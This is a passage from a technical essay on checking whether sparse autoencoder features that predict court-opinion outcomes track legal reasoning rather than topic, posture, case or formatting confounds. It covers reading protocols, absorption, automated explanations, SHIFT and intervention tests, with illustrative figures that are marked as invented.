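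A feature can miss the cutoff because the sample is too small or because another feature has the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. Enkhbayar also concludes that the features with the most negative values are misleading, but the method relies on some values being negative by chance. The calculation also treats the features as normally distributed, which is doubtful when many of their values are exactly zero.

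All these corrections account for chance but not confounding, so a feature that responds to employment law could pass any of them if the analyst used the pooled AUC. Stratification removes the confounds that someone has coded, and reading the passages can reveal others.

### A protocol for reading

The numbers in this protocol are suggestions, but the analyst should fix them before looking at any passage.

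1. Select the 40 features with the most extreme within-stratum AUCs among those that pass the correction. Add the 20 with the most extreme pooled AUCs for comparison.
2. For each feature, find the 20 passages with the highest activation and count how many cases they come from.
3. Make a second list of 20 top passages with at most one per case. Add ten passages from the middle of the feature's active range and ten from the bottom.
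4. Add ten near misses, which are passages on the same issue that resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive.
5. Mix in decoys made from random directions in activation space and from random sets of passages.
6. Remove the outcomes and AUCs, and highlight the words on which the feature is active.
7. Have two readers independently describe what each feature follows and classify it as content, topic, posture, case or format. A format feature follows layout or punctuation, such as section headings.
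8. Give the readers new passages without highlights and ask them to predict, from their own descriptions, which ones activate the feature.

The first list has no limit per case, so that readers can see whether one case dominates it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* made a similar count for neurons.

The 2024 paper checked that each neuron's strongest prompts came from at least two of the datasets that made up its corpus. The second list shows whether the pattern holds outside the dominant case.

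For the middle and low ranges, the analyst can borrow a method from Dugan and colleagues, who use SAE features to detect AI-generated text. They sort documents into bins by the feature's highest activation in each document, with a separate bin for documents where it is inactive. They cut a short snippet around the strongest token and highlight every token above 10% of the feature's overall maximum. A language model writes a description of the feature from ten such snippets, then uses that description to predict the bins of 50 documents.

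Near misses are most useful when they closely resemble the active passages. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose inactive sentences by their similarity to active ones and found that these exposed faulty explanations more effectively. For example, if the active passages are about pretext, a good near miss is an inactive passage in which the court discusses pretext but rejects the claim.

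The readers' agreement should be reported as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 48 of 60 features, and would agree on 30% by chance given how often each uses the five categories, kappa is (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.71. A third reader can settle the other 12 features. Reading 50 passages for each of the 60 features takes one reader 25 hours at half a minute per passage, not counting the decoys and the prediction test.

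### Five features from an invented corpus

The next table uses invented figures to show what the protocol might produce for a corpus with several passages from each case. Win rates differ more between issues here than in the earlier illustrative corpus, where the issue alone could not give an AUC above 0.708.

| Feature | Pooled AUC | Within-stratum AUC | Cases in the top 20 passages | What the passages share | Kind |
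|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.52 | 19 | Promotions, supervisors and complaints at work | Topic |
| B | 0.71 | 0.51 | 20 | "In the light most favorable to the verdict" | Posture |
| C | 0.77 | 0.66 | 4, with 17 passages from one case | A night shift at one warehouse | Case |
| D | 0.62 | 0.61 | 17 | Numbered section headings | Format |
| E | 0.74 | 0.70 | 18 | The court finds that a stated reason conflicts with the record | Content candidate |

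Feature A has the highest pooled AUC but is close to chance among passages with the same issue and posture. Feature B shows the same drop, but seems to depend on posture rather than issue. Stratifying by issue alone would still lower A to about 0.52, while B might stay near 0.68 because verdict appeals and summary-judgment appeals would share a stratum. Both features are in the table only because the protocol includes some with a high pooled AUC.

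Feature C would pass a check based only on the within-stratum AUC. One long case can supply a large share of the winning passages in its stratum, so a feature that activates on that case's facts separates wins from losses in that stratum. The analyst can confirm this by removing the case and recomputing the AUC, which should fall to about 0.5.

The passages that activate Feature D come from many cases, and the feature hardly changes within strata. Winning opinions in this corpus tend to be longer and have more headings, but nobody recorded length as a confound, so the problem is visible only from reading the passages.

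Feature E is the only one that might track the courts' reasoning, but it could still depend on a stock phrase, a few judges or sentences that reveal the result.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

Suppose feature E is active in 4,000 passages. The 20 passages where it is most active are 0.5% of them, but the feature's AUC depends on all 4,000. The top 20 might all be rejections of an employer's explanation, while the weaker ones might include any passage with a contrast introduced by "but". A description based only on the top 20 would then be wrong about most of the passages that the classifier uses.

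The top passages also depend on the collection the analyst searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran four collections of sentences through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of several neurons. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date, and in novels, on people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each pattern looked convincing by itself, but the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

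Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top examples or a random selection. The table shows how often they found a pattern.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% |

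Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this to the arrangement of the sentence vectors. Similar sentences have nearby vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between collections. The reading protocol therefore includes random directions as decoys. If readers classify the decoys as "content" as often as they do the real candidates, their classifications are weak evidence about the candidates.

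The experiment used neurons and whole-sentence vectors. SAE features may be less prone to the illusion, but what they appear to represent can still depend on the corpus. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC was only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not activate on the French phrase itself. From the English examples alone, the feature would seem to represent the concept of a living room.

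An analyst of court opinions can check whether a feature's description is too narrow by searching other collections, such as trial-court opinions, briefs and newspaper articles, for texts that activate it. Suppose feature E has been described as "finds the employer's reason unconvincing". If it is also active when a sports reporter contradicts a coach's excuse, it may respond to contradiction in general. The description would then be too narrow, though the feature could still be useful for predicting outcomes.

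### Exceptions that the examples hide

A feature's top examples don't show where it should have been active but wasn't. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied such misses using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words that start with S (F1 of 0.81). But it was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe classified it correctly.

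A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe was only about a fifth of the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount in the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component in that direction from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

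They call this absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE could represent it with two active features. It can produce the same reconstruction with one by including the S direction in the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive. In a toy example with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's version of the more general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

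The same could happen with court opinions. A general feature for "the employer's reason conflicts with the record" might be inactive when the employer has changed its explanation over time, because another feature represents that situation. The general feature's top examples would all fit its description, so reading them would not reveal the missing passages. The near misses in the protocol can reveal them. When a passage fits the description but the feature is inactive, the analyst should check which other active features have directions similar to a probe for the same property. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends this test from first letters to families of concepts. It counts a case as full absorption if all the main features are inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the activation along the probe's direction.

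Splitting is a related problem in which a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". The usual test is to add features to a classifier one at a time. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows Chanin and colleagues in treating it as a sign of splitting when an extra feature raises F1 by more than 0.03.

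Splitting can push content features far down the ranking. Suppose a kind of reasoning occurs in 60% of winning passages and 10% of losing ones. By the earlier formula, a single feature for it would have an AUC of 0.75. If the SAE splits it into ten features that are never active together, each active in 6% of wins and 1% of losses, each has an AUC of 0.525. The narrower features may also look like topic features, because one could be active only in age-discrimination cases and another only in pay cases. Grouping features with similar descriptions or directions and testing each group as a unit can recover the signal, provided the analyst forms the groups without using the outcomes.

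### Explanations written by language models

No one can read passages for tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the explanations. A second model uses each explanation to predict where the feature is active, and the explanation's score is the accuracy of those predictions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five ways to score explanations with less compute. It also gave guidelines for writing explanations that fit more than just the passages that activate a feature most strongly.

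A high interpretability score does not show that the SAE has learned anything specific to the language model. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random components scored an average of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

An individual feature's score also depends heavily on which passages happen to be in the sample. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of score variance that came from lasting differences between features. One of their scores, detection, measures how well a model can tell from a feature's description which texts activate it.

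| What changed | Reliability of detection, Pythia-160M | Reliability of detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw of example texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection was the most stable of the four scores tested. The average over all features hardly changed between corpora (0.66 to 0.69 for Pythia), even though the scores of individual features changed a lot. For three of the four scores, the ten best-explained features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would. An analyst who keeps only well-explained features should therefore score features on several draws. Low reliability across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may be specific to one kind of text. But the scores also changed a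 lot between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is less likely.

Some descriptions are wrong. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, a feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

More often, a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, a model will probably describe the feature as active on "Tom", and that description will get a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some of the descriptions into search patterns. About half of the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the others were too broad to varying degrees. Similarly, "mentions pretext" could get a high score as the description of a feature that is active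 only when the court accepts the evidence of pretext, unless the test includes passages where the court rejects it.

### Trying to break an explanation

An analyst can write exceptions rather than wait for them to turn up in the corpus. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for features that supposedly represent reasoning. They compared worked solutions and other step-by-step answers with general web text, and selected the 100 features in each setting whose activations differed most. This is like choosing features by how well they separate winning opinions from losing ones.

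They then took a few words that strongly activated each feature and inserted them into ordinary web text. In the main experiments, this significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Counting only large increases, the share was 23% to 66%.

For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words, a language model proposed what each one detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original examples. The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whatever came next.

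Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity favours such cues. Suppose reasoning adds a fixed cue of length 0.5 in one direction and a component of length 1 that varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions. Each of those directions then receives about 0.1. A sparsity penalty that sets every value below 0.3 to zero keeps part of the cue and almost nothing of the rest. A court's reasoning can similarly take many forms, while the phrase "a jury could find" stays the same. But the calculation assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If it has one, as in the simple model with a content vector c, an SAE could keep it.

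None of the 248 features passed, but the standard was very strict. The model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and even a useful feature may fail on text written to defeat it. Testing a feature already known to follow the intended property would show whether any feature can pass. The original comparison also mixed reasoning with genre, since worked mathematics differs from web text in many other ways. Selecting features by comparing court opinions within the same stratum would reduce such differences.

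For feature E, a legal reader could write sentences such as "Orlov offers no evidence that the stated reason conflicts with the record", which should leave the feature inactive. They could also restate a successful argument without its usual vocabulary. Reporting how often the feature responds correctly would be more informative than rejecting it after a few counterexamples.

### Judging a feature by its weights

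The weights of the SAE and the language model give evidence about a feature that doesn't depend on which passages are chosen. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each feature's encoder weights with the model's input vectors for every token to find which tokens tend to activate it. They also compare its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next token to find which tokens the feature makes more likely.

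A feature passes Liu and Deng's test if its ten strongest tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. In the output comparison, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed, averaged over layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none passed in the early layers and more than half did in the last one, while the input comparison showed the opposite trend. The shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, but the trends across layers were similar with other cutoffs.

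A language model that was not shown the results agreed well with the classification (κ = 0.83). In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that failed.

This method can quickly identify a feature for the word "pretext", whatever corpus the analyst uses. It is less useful for confirming a content feature, because a court's assessment of the evidence does not correspond to a small set of similar words. Word lists can also combine opposites. One feature that passed had both "trust" and "distrust" among its top tokens, so a list for a legal feature might not show whether the court accepted or rejected an argument.

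In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and train the model's later layers to describe the feature in words. The trained model can also describe features it was not trained on, including those of other SAEs. The analyst therefore does not have to collect examples for every feature, but still has to check the descriptions against real passages.

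### What inspection has caught

Kantamneni and colleagues found several dataset flaws by examining the best feature for each task. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a feature with an AUC of 0.82 was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end with a space. In another dataset, a feature for strings of numbers identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78.

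Reading the texts can also reveal wrong labels. CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences that activated it despite being labelled grammatical contained errors. The researchers had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. Some of those differences are probably the models' mistakes, since human judges in the original study had disagreed with 13% of the labels. In a legal corpus, passages where a strong feature contradicts the outcome code would be a good place to look for coding errors.

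The findings about CoLA and punctuation did not require an SAE. Logistic regression on the activations identified many of the same mislabelled sentences in CoLA. When the researchers applied the probe for AI text to 2.8 million tokens from a general corpus, it was most active on punctuation.

SAEs did not improve prediction either. The researchers compared probes on SAE features with five ordinary methods on 113 datasets, using validation data to choose a method for each dataset. They chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The results were no better with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

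The choice of baseline also affected the comparison. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. When the baselines included a probe that read the whole text and learned how much weight to give each token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) attributes negative results like these to tasks where the researcher already knows which concept to detect, and argues that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown ones. An uncoded confound is one such unknown concept. A linear probe combines everything that predicts the label into one direction, while an SAE can represent headings and the court's reasoning as separate features. A legal study could reasonably use an ordinary probe as the benchmark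 for prediction and SAE features to look for confounds.

Dugan and colleagues used SAE features to audit detectors of AI-written peer reviews. They suspected a shortcut in the data because all the trained detectors were almost perfect. Several of the most influential features depended on formatting or a single word.

| What the feature is active on | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headings | 11 | 54,293 |
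| An opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
| A closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |
| "See" used to refer the reader elsewhere | 42,744 | 755 |

The descriptions of these features all scored above 0.85, which means that they predict the activations well. A feature with a high-scoring description may still not be a legitimate basis for the classification.

Dugan and colleagues argue that a detector of AI text has good reason to use a formatting quirk if AI systems produce it consistently. The quirk would be a poor guide if it came from one set of prompts or disappeared when a model was updated. Formatting is easier to rule out when the label describes a court opinion's outcome, such as "the claimant wins". Numbered headings may predict the outcome in every court and year, but they are not part of the reason the claimant won.

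## Testing the features that survive

Two readers can agree that a feature follows the court's assessment of the evidence and still be wrong. Feature E in the invented corpus, for instance, might respond only to a stock phrase that courts use when they reject an employer's explanation. Applying the readout unchanged to new kinds of case takes the least work, but it is also the easiest check to pass. Editing the texts, removing the rejected features and intervening in the model take more work but can support stronger claims.

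### Applying a frozen readout to new cases

The researcher first freezes the readout by fixing everything fitted or chosen on the training cases, including the layer, the pooling method, the features and their weights. The researcher then applies it to an issue, court or period absent from the training data and computes the within-stratum AUC there. If the researcher adjusts anything after seeing the result, the opinions tested become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

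The test needs enough new opinions to distinguish a useful readout from chance. With 30 wins and 30 losses from separate cases in one stratum, the AUC of a useless readout has a standard deviation of about 0.075, so a score of 0.62 could easily arise by chance. With 150 of each, the standard deviation is 0.033, and 0.62 is more than three standard deviations above 0.5.

A poor score is hard to interpret by itself, so it helps to train a second probe on some of the new opinions and test it on the rest.

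| Frozen readout | Probe trained on the new opinions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The readout uses something that both kinds of case share |
| Poor | Good | The activations separate the outcomes, but the readout relied on something specific to its training cases |
| Good | Poor | There are too few new opinions to train a probe |
| Poor | Poor | The labels are unreliable, the opinions are too few, or the activations do not separate these outcomes |

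A truthfulness probe can perform poorly when frozen but well when retrained. Levinstein and Herrmann found that neural-network probes for truth failed on negated versions of their training statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) discuss this result in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. When they trained such probes on the negated statements, the probes did as well as on the originals. The activations still separated true statements from false ones, so the earlier failure was a fault of the trained probes.

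A feature that scores well on a new issue may still be detecting a shared phrase. Courts write that "the record contradicts" a party's account in employment, housing and search cases, so a feature for those words could transfer well.

### Changing the fact or changing the topic

Edited pairs can show whether a feature responds to a phrase or to the fact it conveys. A lawyer takes a short passage and changes the legally decisive fact while keeping nearly all the wording. In other copies, the lawyer keeps the fact and changes the topic, the names or the wording. In this example, the original passage favours Orlov because it undermines the employer's stated reason.

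| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Fenwick says that it promoted Hale because he had led a team. Its own records show that he had not." |
| Fact changed | "Fenwick says that it promoted Hale because he had led a team. Its own records show that he had." |
| Topic changed | "The landlord says that it chose Hale because he had sent references. Its own records show that he had not." |
| Names changed | "Marlow says that it promoted Reyes because he had led a team. Its own records show that he had not." |
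| Wording changed | "According to Fenwick, Hale got the job for his experience of leading a team. Its files reveal no such experience." |

The housing version keeps the legal point, since a landlord's false reason can also be evidence of discrimination. A search case would change the topic more, but it would be harder to keep the claimant's position equally strong.

The word "not" appears only in the favourable version of the fact pair, so a feature for negation would pass the test. About half of the pairs should therefore have "not" in the unfavourable version instead. For example, if Fenwick says that Orlov had never led a team, "Its own records show that she had" favours Orlov, and "Its own records show that she had not" favours Fenwick.

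The average gap between winning and losing passages in the same stratum is a convenient unit for the score changes, similar to Klein's. The next table gives invented results for four features that the readers had all classified as content.

| What the feature follows | Fact changed | Topic changed | Names changed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conflict with the record | −0.80 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
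| Employment law | −0.04 | −0.70 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| The Fenwick case | −0.03 | −0.35 | −0.65 | −0.08 |
| The phrase "its own records show" | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.75 |

Only the first row supports the readers' judgment. The researcher should set the thresholds in advance, for example a fall of at least 0.5 when the fact changes and a change of less than 0.15 for the other edits. The number of pairs that move in the predicted direction is also informative, because 28 or more of 40 would do so less than 1% of the time if the fact edit moved scores up or down at random.

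Short passages suit this test better than complete opinions. If a lawyer changes one sentence of a long opinion, the rest still supports the original result, and averaging over 5,000 tokens makes the effect of the edit tiny. None of the pairs should be used in training the probe.

### When the model depends on the wording

A feature can fail the rewording test even if it follows the right property, because the language model may represent that property less clearly in unfamiliar wording. Haller and colleagues measured this effect for truth. They altered statements and question-answer pairs from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rearranging them in the style of Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered dataset, using ten language models. They measured how unfamiliar the text was by its perplexity,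 which is higher when a model assigns the words lower probability.

The probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple factual statements, but it fell as perplexity rose. For a neural-network probe, the slope of this decline was −0.43 on those statements, −0.77 on science questions and −1.76 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Across language models, the slope on the simple statements ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised, but a slope standardised in the usual way can't be steeper than −1, so the figures are useful mainly for comparison.

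The decline was at least as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly, so a correct answer did not indicate a robust representation. Translation lowered the AUC sharply even though it hardly raised perplexity.

Some of the decline may come from the choice of layer. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, whose truth might have been easier to decode at another layer. The alterations, such as typos and Yoda's word order, are also unlike court writing. A legal study should use paraphrases in ordinary legal prose and check that the model assigns the original and the paraphrase similar probabilities. If a feature still fails on the paraphrases, training a new probe on them can show whether the activations still separate the outcomes.

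### Removing the rejected features

The researcher can also test the readers' judgments by removing every feature they classified as topic, posture, case or format. In a readout built from SAE features, this means setting their weights to zero. To remove feature i from a full activation vector h, the researcher subtracts its contribution:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation strength and dᵢ is its direction. The subtraction doesn't change the other features or the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) does the equivalent by setting features to zero in the reconstruction and adding back the original reconstruction error.

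Suppose a readout with features A to E has a pooled AUC of 0.88 and a within-stratum AUC of 0.66 on held-out cases. Removing A to D changes these to 0.74 and 0.70. The pooled score falls because the readout can no longer use the topic or the posture. The within-stratum score rises because the topic and posture features varied among opinions in the same stratum without following the outcome, which added noise. If the within-stratum score had fallen towards 0.5, the signal would not have been coming from feature E, and the readers would have had to re-examine the features they rejected.

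### SHIFT on a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this kind called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on the task of telling professors from nurses by their short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. In the test data, each profession had equal numbers of men and women.

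The method has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the language model's activations for the training biographies.
2. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss, and keep the most influential ones.
3. Read the texts that most activate each of these features, look at which words it makes the model more likely to produce, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
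4. Set the irrelevant features to zero while the model processes the text.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biographies, using the changed activations.

The effect of a feature in step 2 is the change in the loss m when its activation a becomes zero:

effect = m(with a = 0) − m(with a unchanged)

Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximated the effect of changing a feature's activation from its original value, a, to zero. They multiplied the change, −a, by the gradient of the loss averaged over ten points between a and zero.

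This left 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. The table gives accuracies on the balanced test data. "Gender" is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, which should be 50%. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of profession and gender.

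| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
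| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

After features were removed and the classifiers retrained, they were about as accurate as classifiers trained on balanced data, even though every labelled example was still a male professor or a female nurse. This matters for a legal corpus in which the label and the topic coincide, because a person reading the features can use knowledge that the labels don't contain.

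This evidence is limited because Marks and colleagues built the gender confound into the data and judged the features themselves, so they knew what to look for. Recognising words associated with women is also easier than deciding whether a feature for "a jury could find" concerns posture or reasoning. Random features are an easy baseline to beat here too, so a legal study should use similarly influential features that the readers accepted as its comparison.

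Removing features without retraining also helped much less on Gemma than on Pythia. Another method, which classifies each text by how close its representation is to a list of named concepts, reached 90.2% on Gemma without balanced labels. This beat SHIFT before retraining but not after.

### A benchmark based on SHIFT

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned SHIFT into a score for comparing SAEs, which they call spurious correlation removal (SCR). A second probe, trained to predict the confound, replaces the human reader. The benchmark removes the features that contribute most to this probe and measures the original classifier again without retraining it:

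SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with unbiased training − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means removing the features recovers all the accuracy lost to the confound, and 0 means it recovers none. By the same formula, the SHIFT results before retraining are (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. These two values are not comparable with benchmark scores, because people chose the SHIFT features and removed them at several points in the model.

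The benchmark uses four pairs of professions with gender as the confound, and four pairs of product categories with review sentiment as the confound. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, focusing on removing 20 features. The basic design, with the training objective given earlier, did worst. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, did best at the usual levels of sparsity. Most designs did worse as the number of features per SAE rose from about 4,000 to 65,000, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Feature splitting may explain this, because removing 20 narrow features can leave much of a broad concept in place. The Matryoshka advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

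These rankings now look doubtful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the score on synthetic activations whose true features are known, using the toolkit from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). With ten features removed, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones. The rank correlation between the score and one measure of true quality was 0.65 with ten features removed but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower when 500 were removed. On a real language model, the score sometimes fell as an SAE's training progressed.

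Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, recommends against using the score, so a high score is a weak reason to prefer one SAE for a legal study. The audit does not undermine SHIFT itself, which measures whether removing particular features improves a particular classifier. A researcher can test this directly on held-out opinions.

### Intervening while the model answers

The tests so far measure what a readout can extract from the activations. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing it while the model is answering and seeing whether the answer changes. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) show why extraction and use need separate evidence. They wrote 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries and sometimes gave a language model a false norm. For example, the prompt might state that people in Indonesia open a gift as soon as they receive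 it, when they generally do not.

A linear probe on the activations just before the answer predicted whether the model would resist the false norm. Arif and colleagues compared scores only within each country, so the reported AUC is a within-stratum AUC. It was 0.791 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.841 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.917 for Qwen-3.5-27B, compared with about 0.65 to 0.68 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompt. These results don't show which information in the activations produces the answer.

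The next experiment stopped later tokens from attending to the false norm in 400 prompts for Llama and Gemma. The share of answers that followed the country's real norm rose from 18.0% to 58.0% for Llama and from 14.2% to 66.5% for Gemma, almost exactly the shares when the prompt contained no norm. Blocking attention to an equally long part of the situation's description had no such effect.

The layer at which the intervention was made also mattered. In all three models, Arif and colleagues replaced the activations at the norm's own tokens with the average activation for the rest of the situation. Doing this before the middle layers raised the share of correct answers by 29.5 to 54.0 percentage points, but doing it after them raised it by only 7.5 to 8.2. By then, the model had already used most of the information about the norm from those tokens. A probe on the later activations could probably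 still detect the norm, although the study did not test this.

The models' knowledge of the country was also present but often did not determine their answers. Llama resisted the false norm in 25.5% of the scenarios it answered correctly when told only the country. Blocking the norm raised this to 88.9%. For Gemma, the figures were 17.6% and 85.7%.

Arif and colleagues intervened on the norm rather than the direction their probe found, so their study does not show whether the models use that direction. In the experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues removed the SAE features themselves, which is closer to the test needed for a legal feature.

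To test feature E in this way, a researcher could give the model the facts of Orlov's case without the outcome and ask who should win. At the layer where the SAE reads the activations, the researcher would remove the feature, or raise it to a strength it often reaches in real opinions, and record the change in the log-odds of the answer "Orlov". A fall in her probability from 60% to 45% is a change of −0.61. The test needs several comparisons:

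- Other features with similar activation strengths show how much any disturbance of that size changes the answer.
- Topic features from the same stratum show whether E affects the answer more than the subject does.
- Questions on unrelated matters show whether the intervention simply damages the model.
- Cases in which the employer should win show whether E affects the assessment of the evidence or just makes the model favour employees.

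If removing E has no effect, the model may not use E, another feature may supply the same information, or the model may have used E in an earlier layer. E could still carry content, since it would still separate outcomes on new issues and respond to the decisive fact. The researcher could then claim that E indicates the court's assessment, but not that the model relies on E when it answers.

### What to report

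Other researchers can judge the separation only if they can see the choices behind it. A report should state:

- **Label and texts.** What counts as a win, which passages the researcher deleted, and how often a hand check disagreed with the label, issue and posture codes.
- **Splits.** The number of cases as well as texts, what the split kept together, and which issues, courts and periods it held out. The report should also say whether anyone changed the readout after seeing those results.
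- **Strata.** How the researcher defined them, the wins and losses in each, how many they dropped, and how the average weights the rest.
- **Baselines.** Scores for the issue and posture codes, word counts, random features and outcomes shuffled within strata, all on the same test cases.
- **Scores.** Pooled and within-stratum AUC side by side for every readout, with uncertainty calculated by resampling cases. The number of layers, pooling methods and SAEs tried belongs here too.
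- **Features.** The SAE, the number, the description, both AUCs and each reader's classification for every feature inspected, including the decoys and those the readers rejected.
- **Tests.** The edited pairs and the score change for each, the scores before and after removing features, and every intervention, including those with no effect.

The rejected features matter because they show how many features were tested. If readers inspect 60 features and each has a 5% chance of passing the edit tests by luck, about three will pass even if none carries content.
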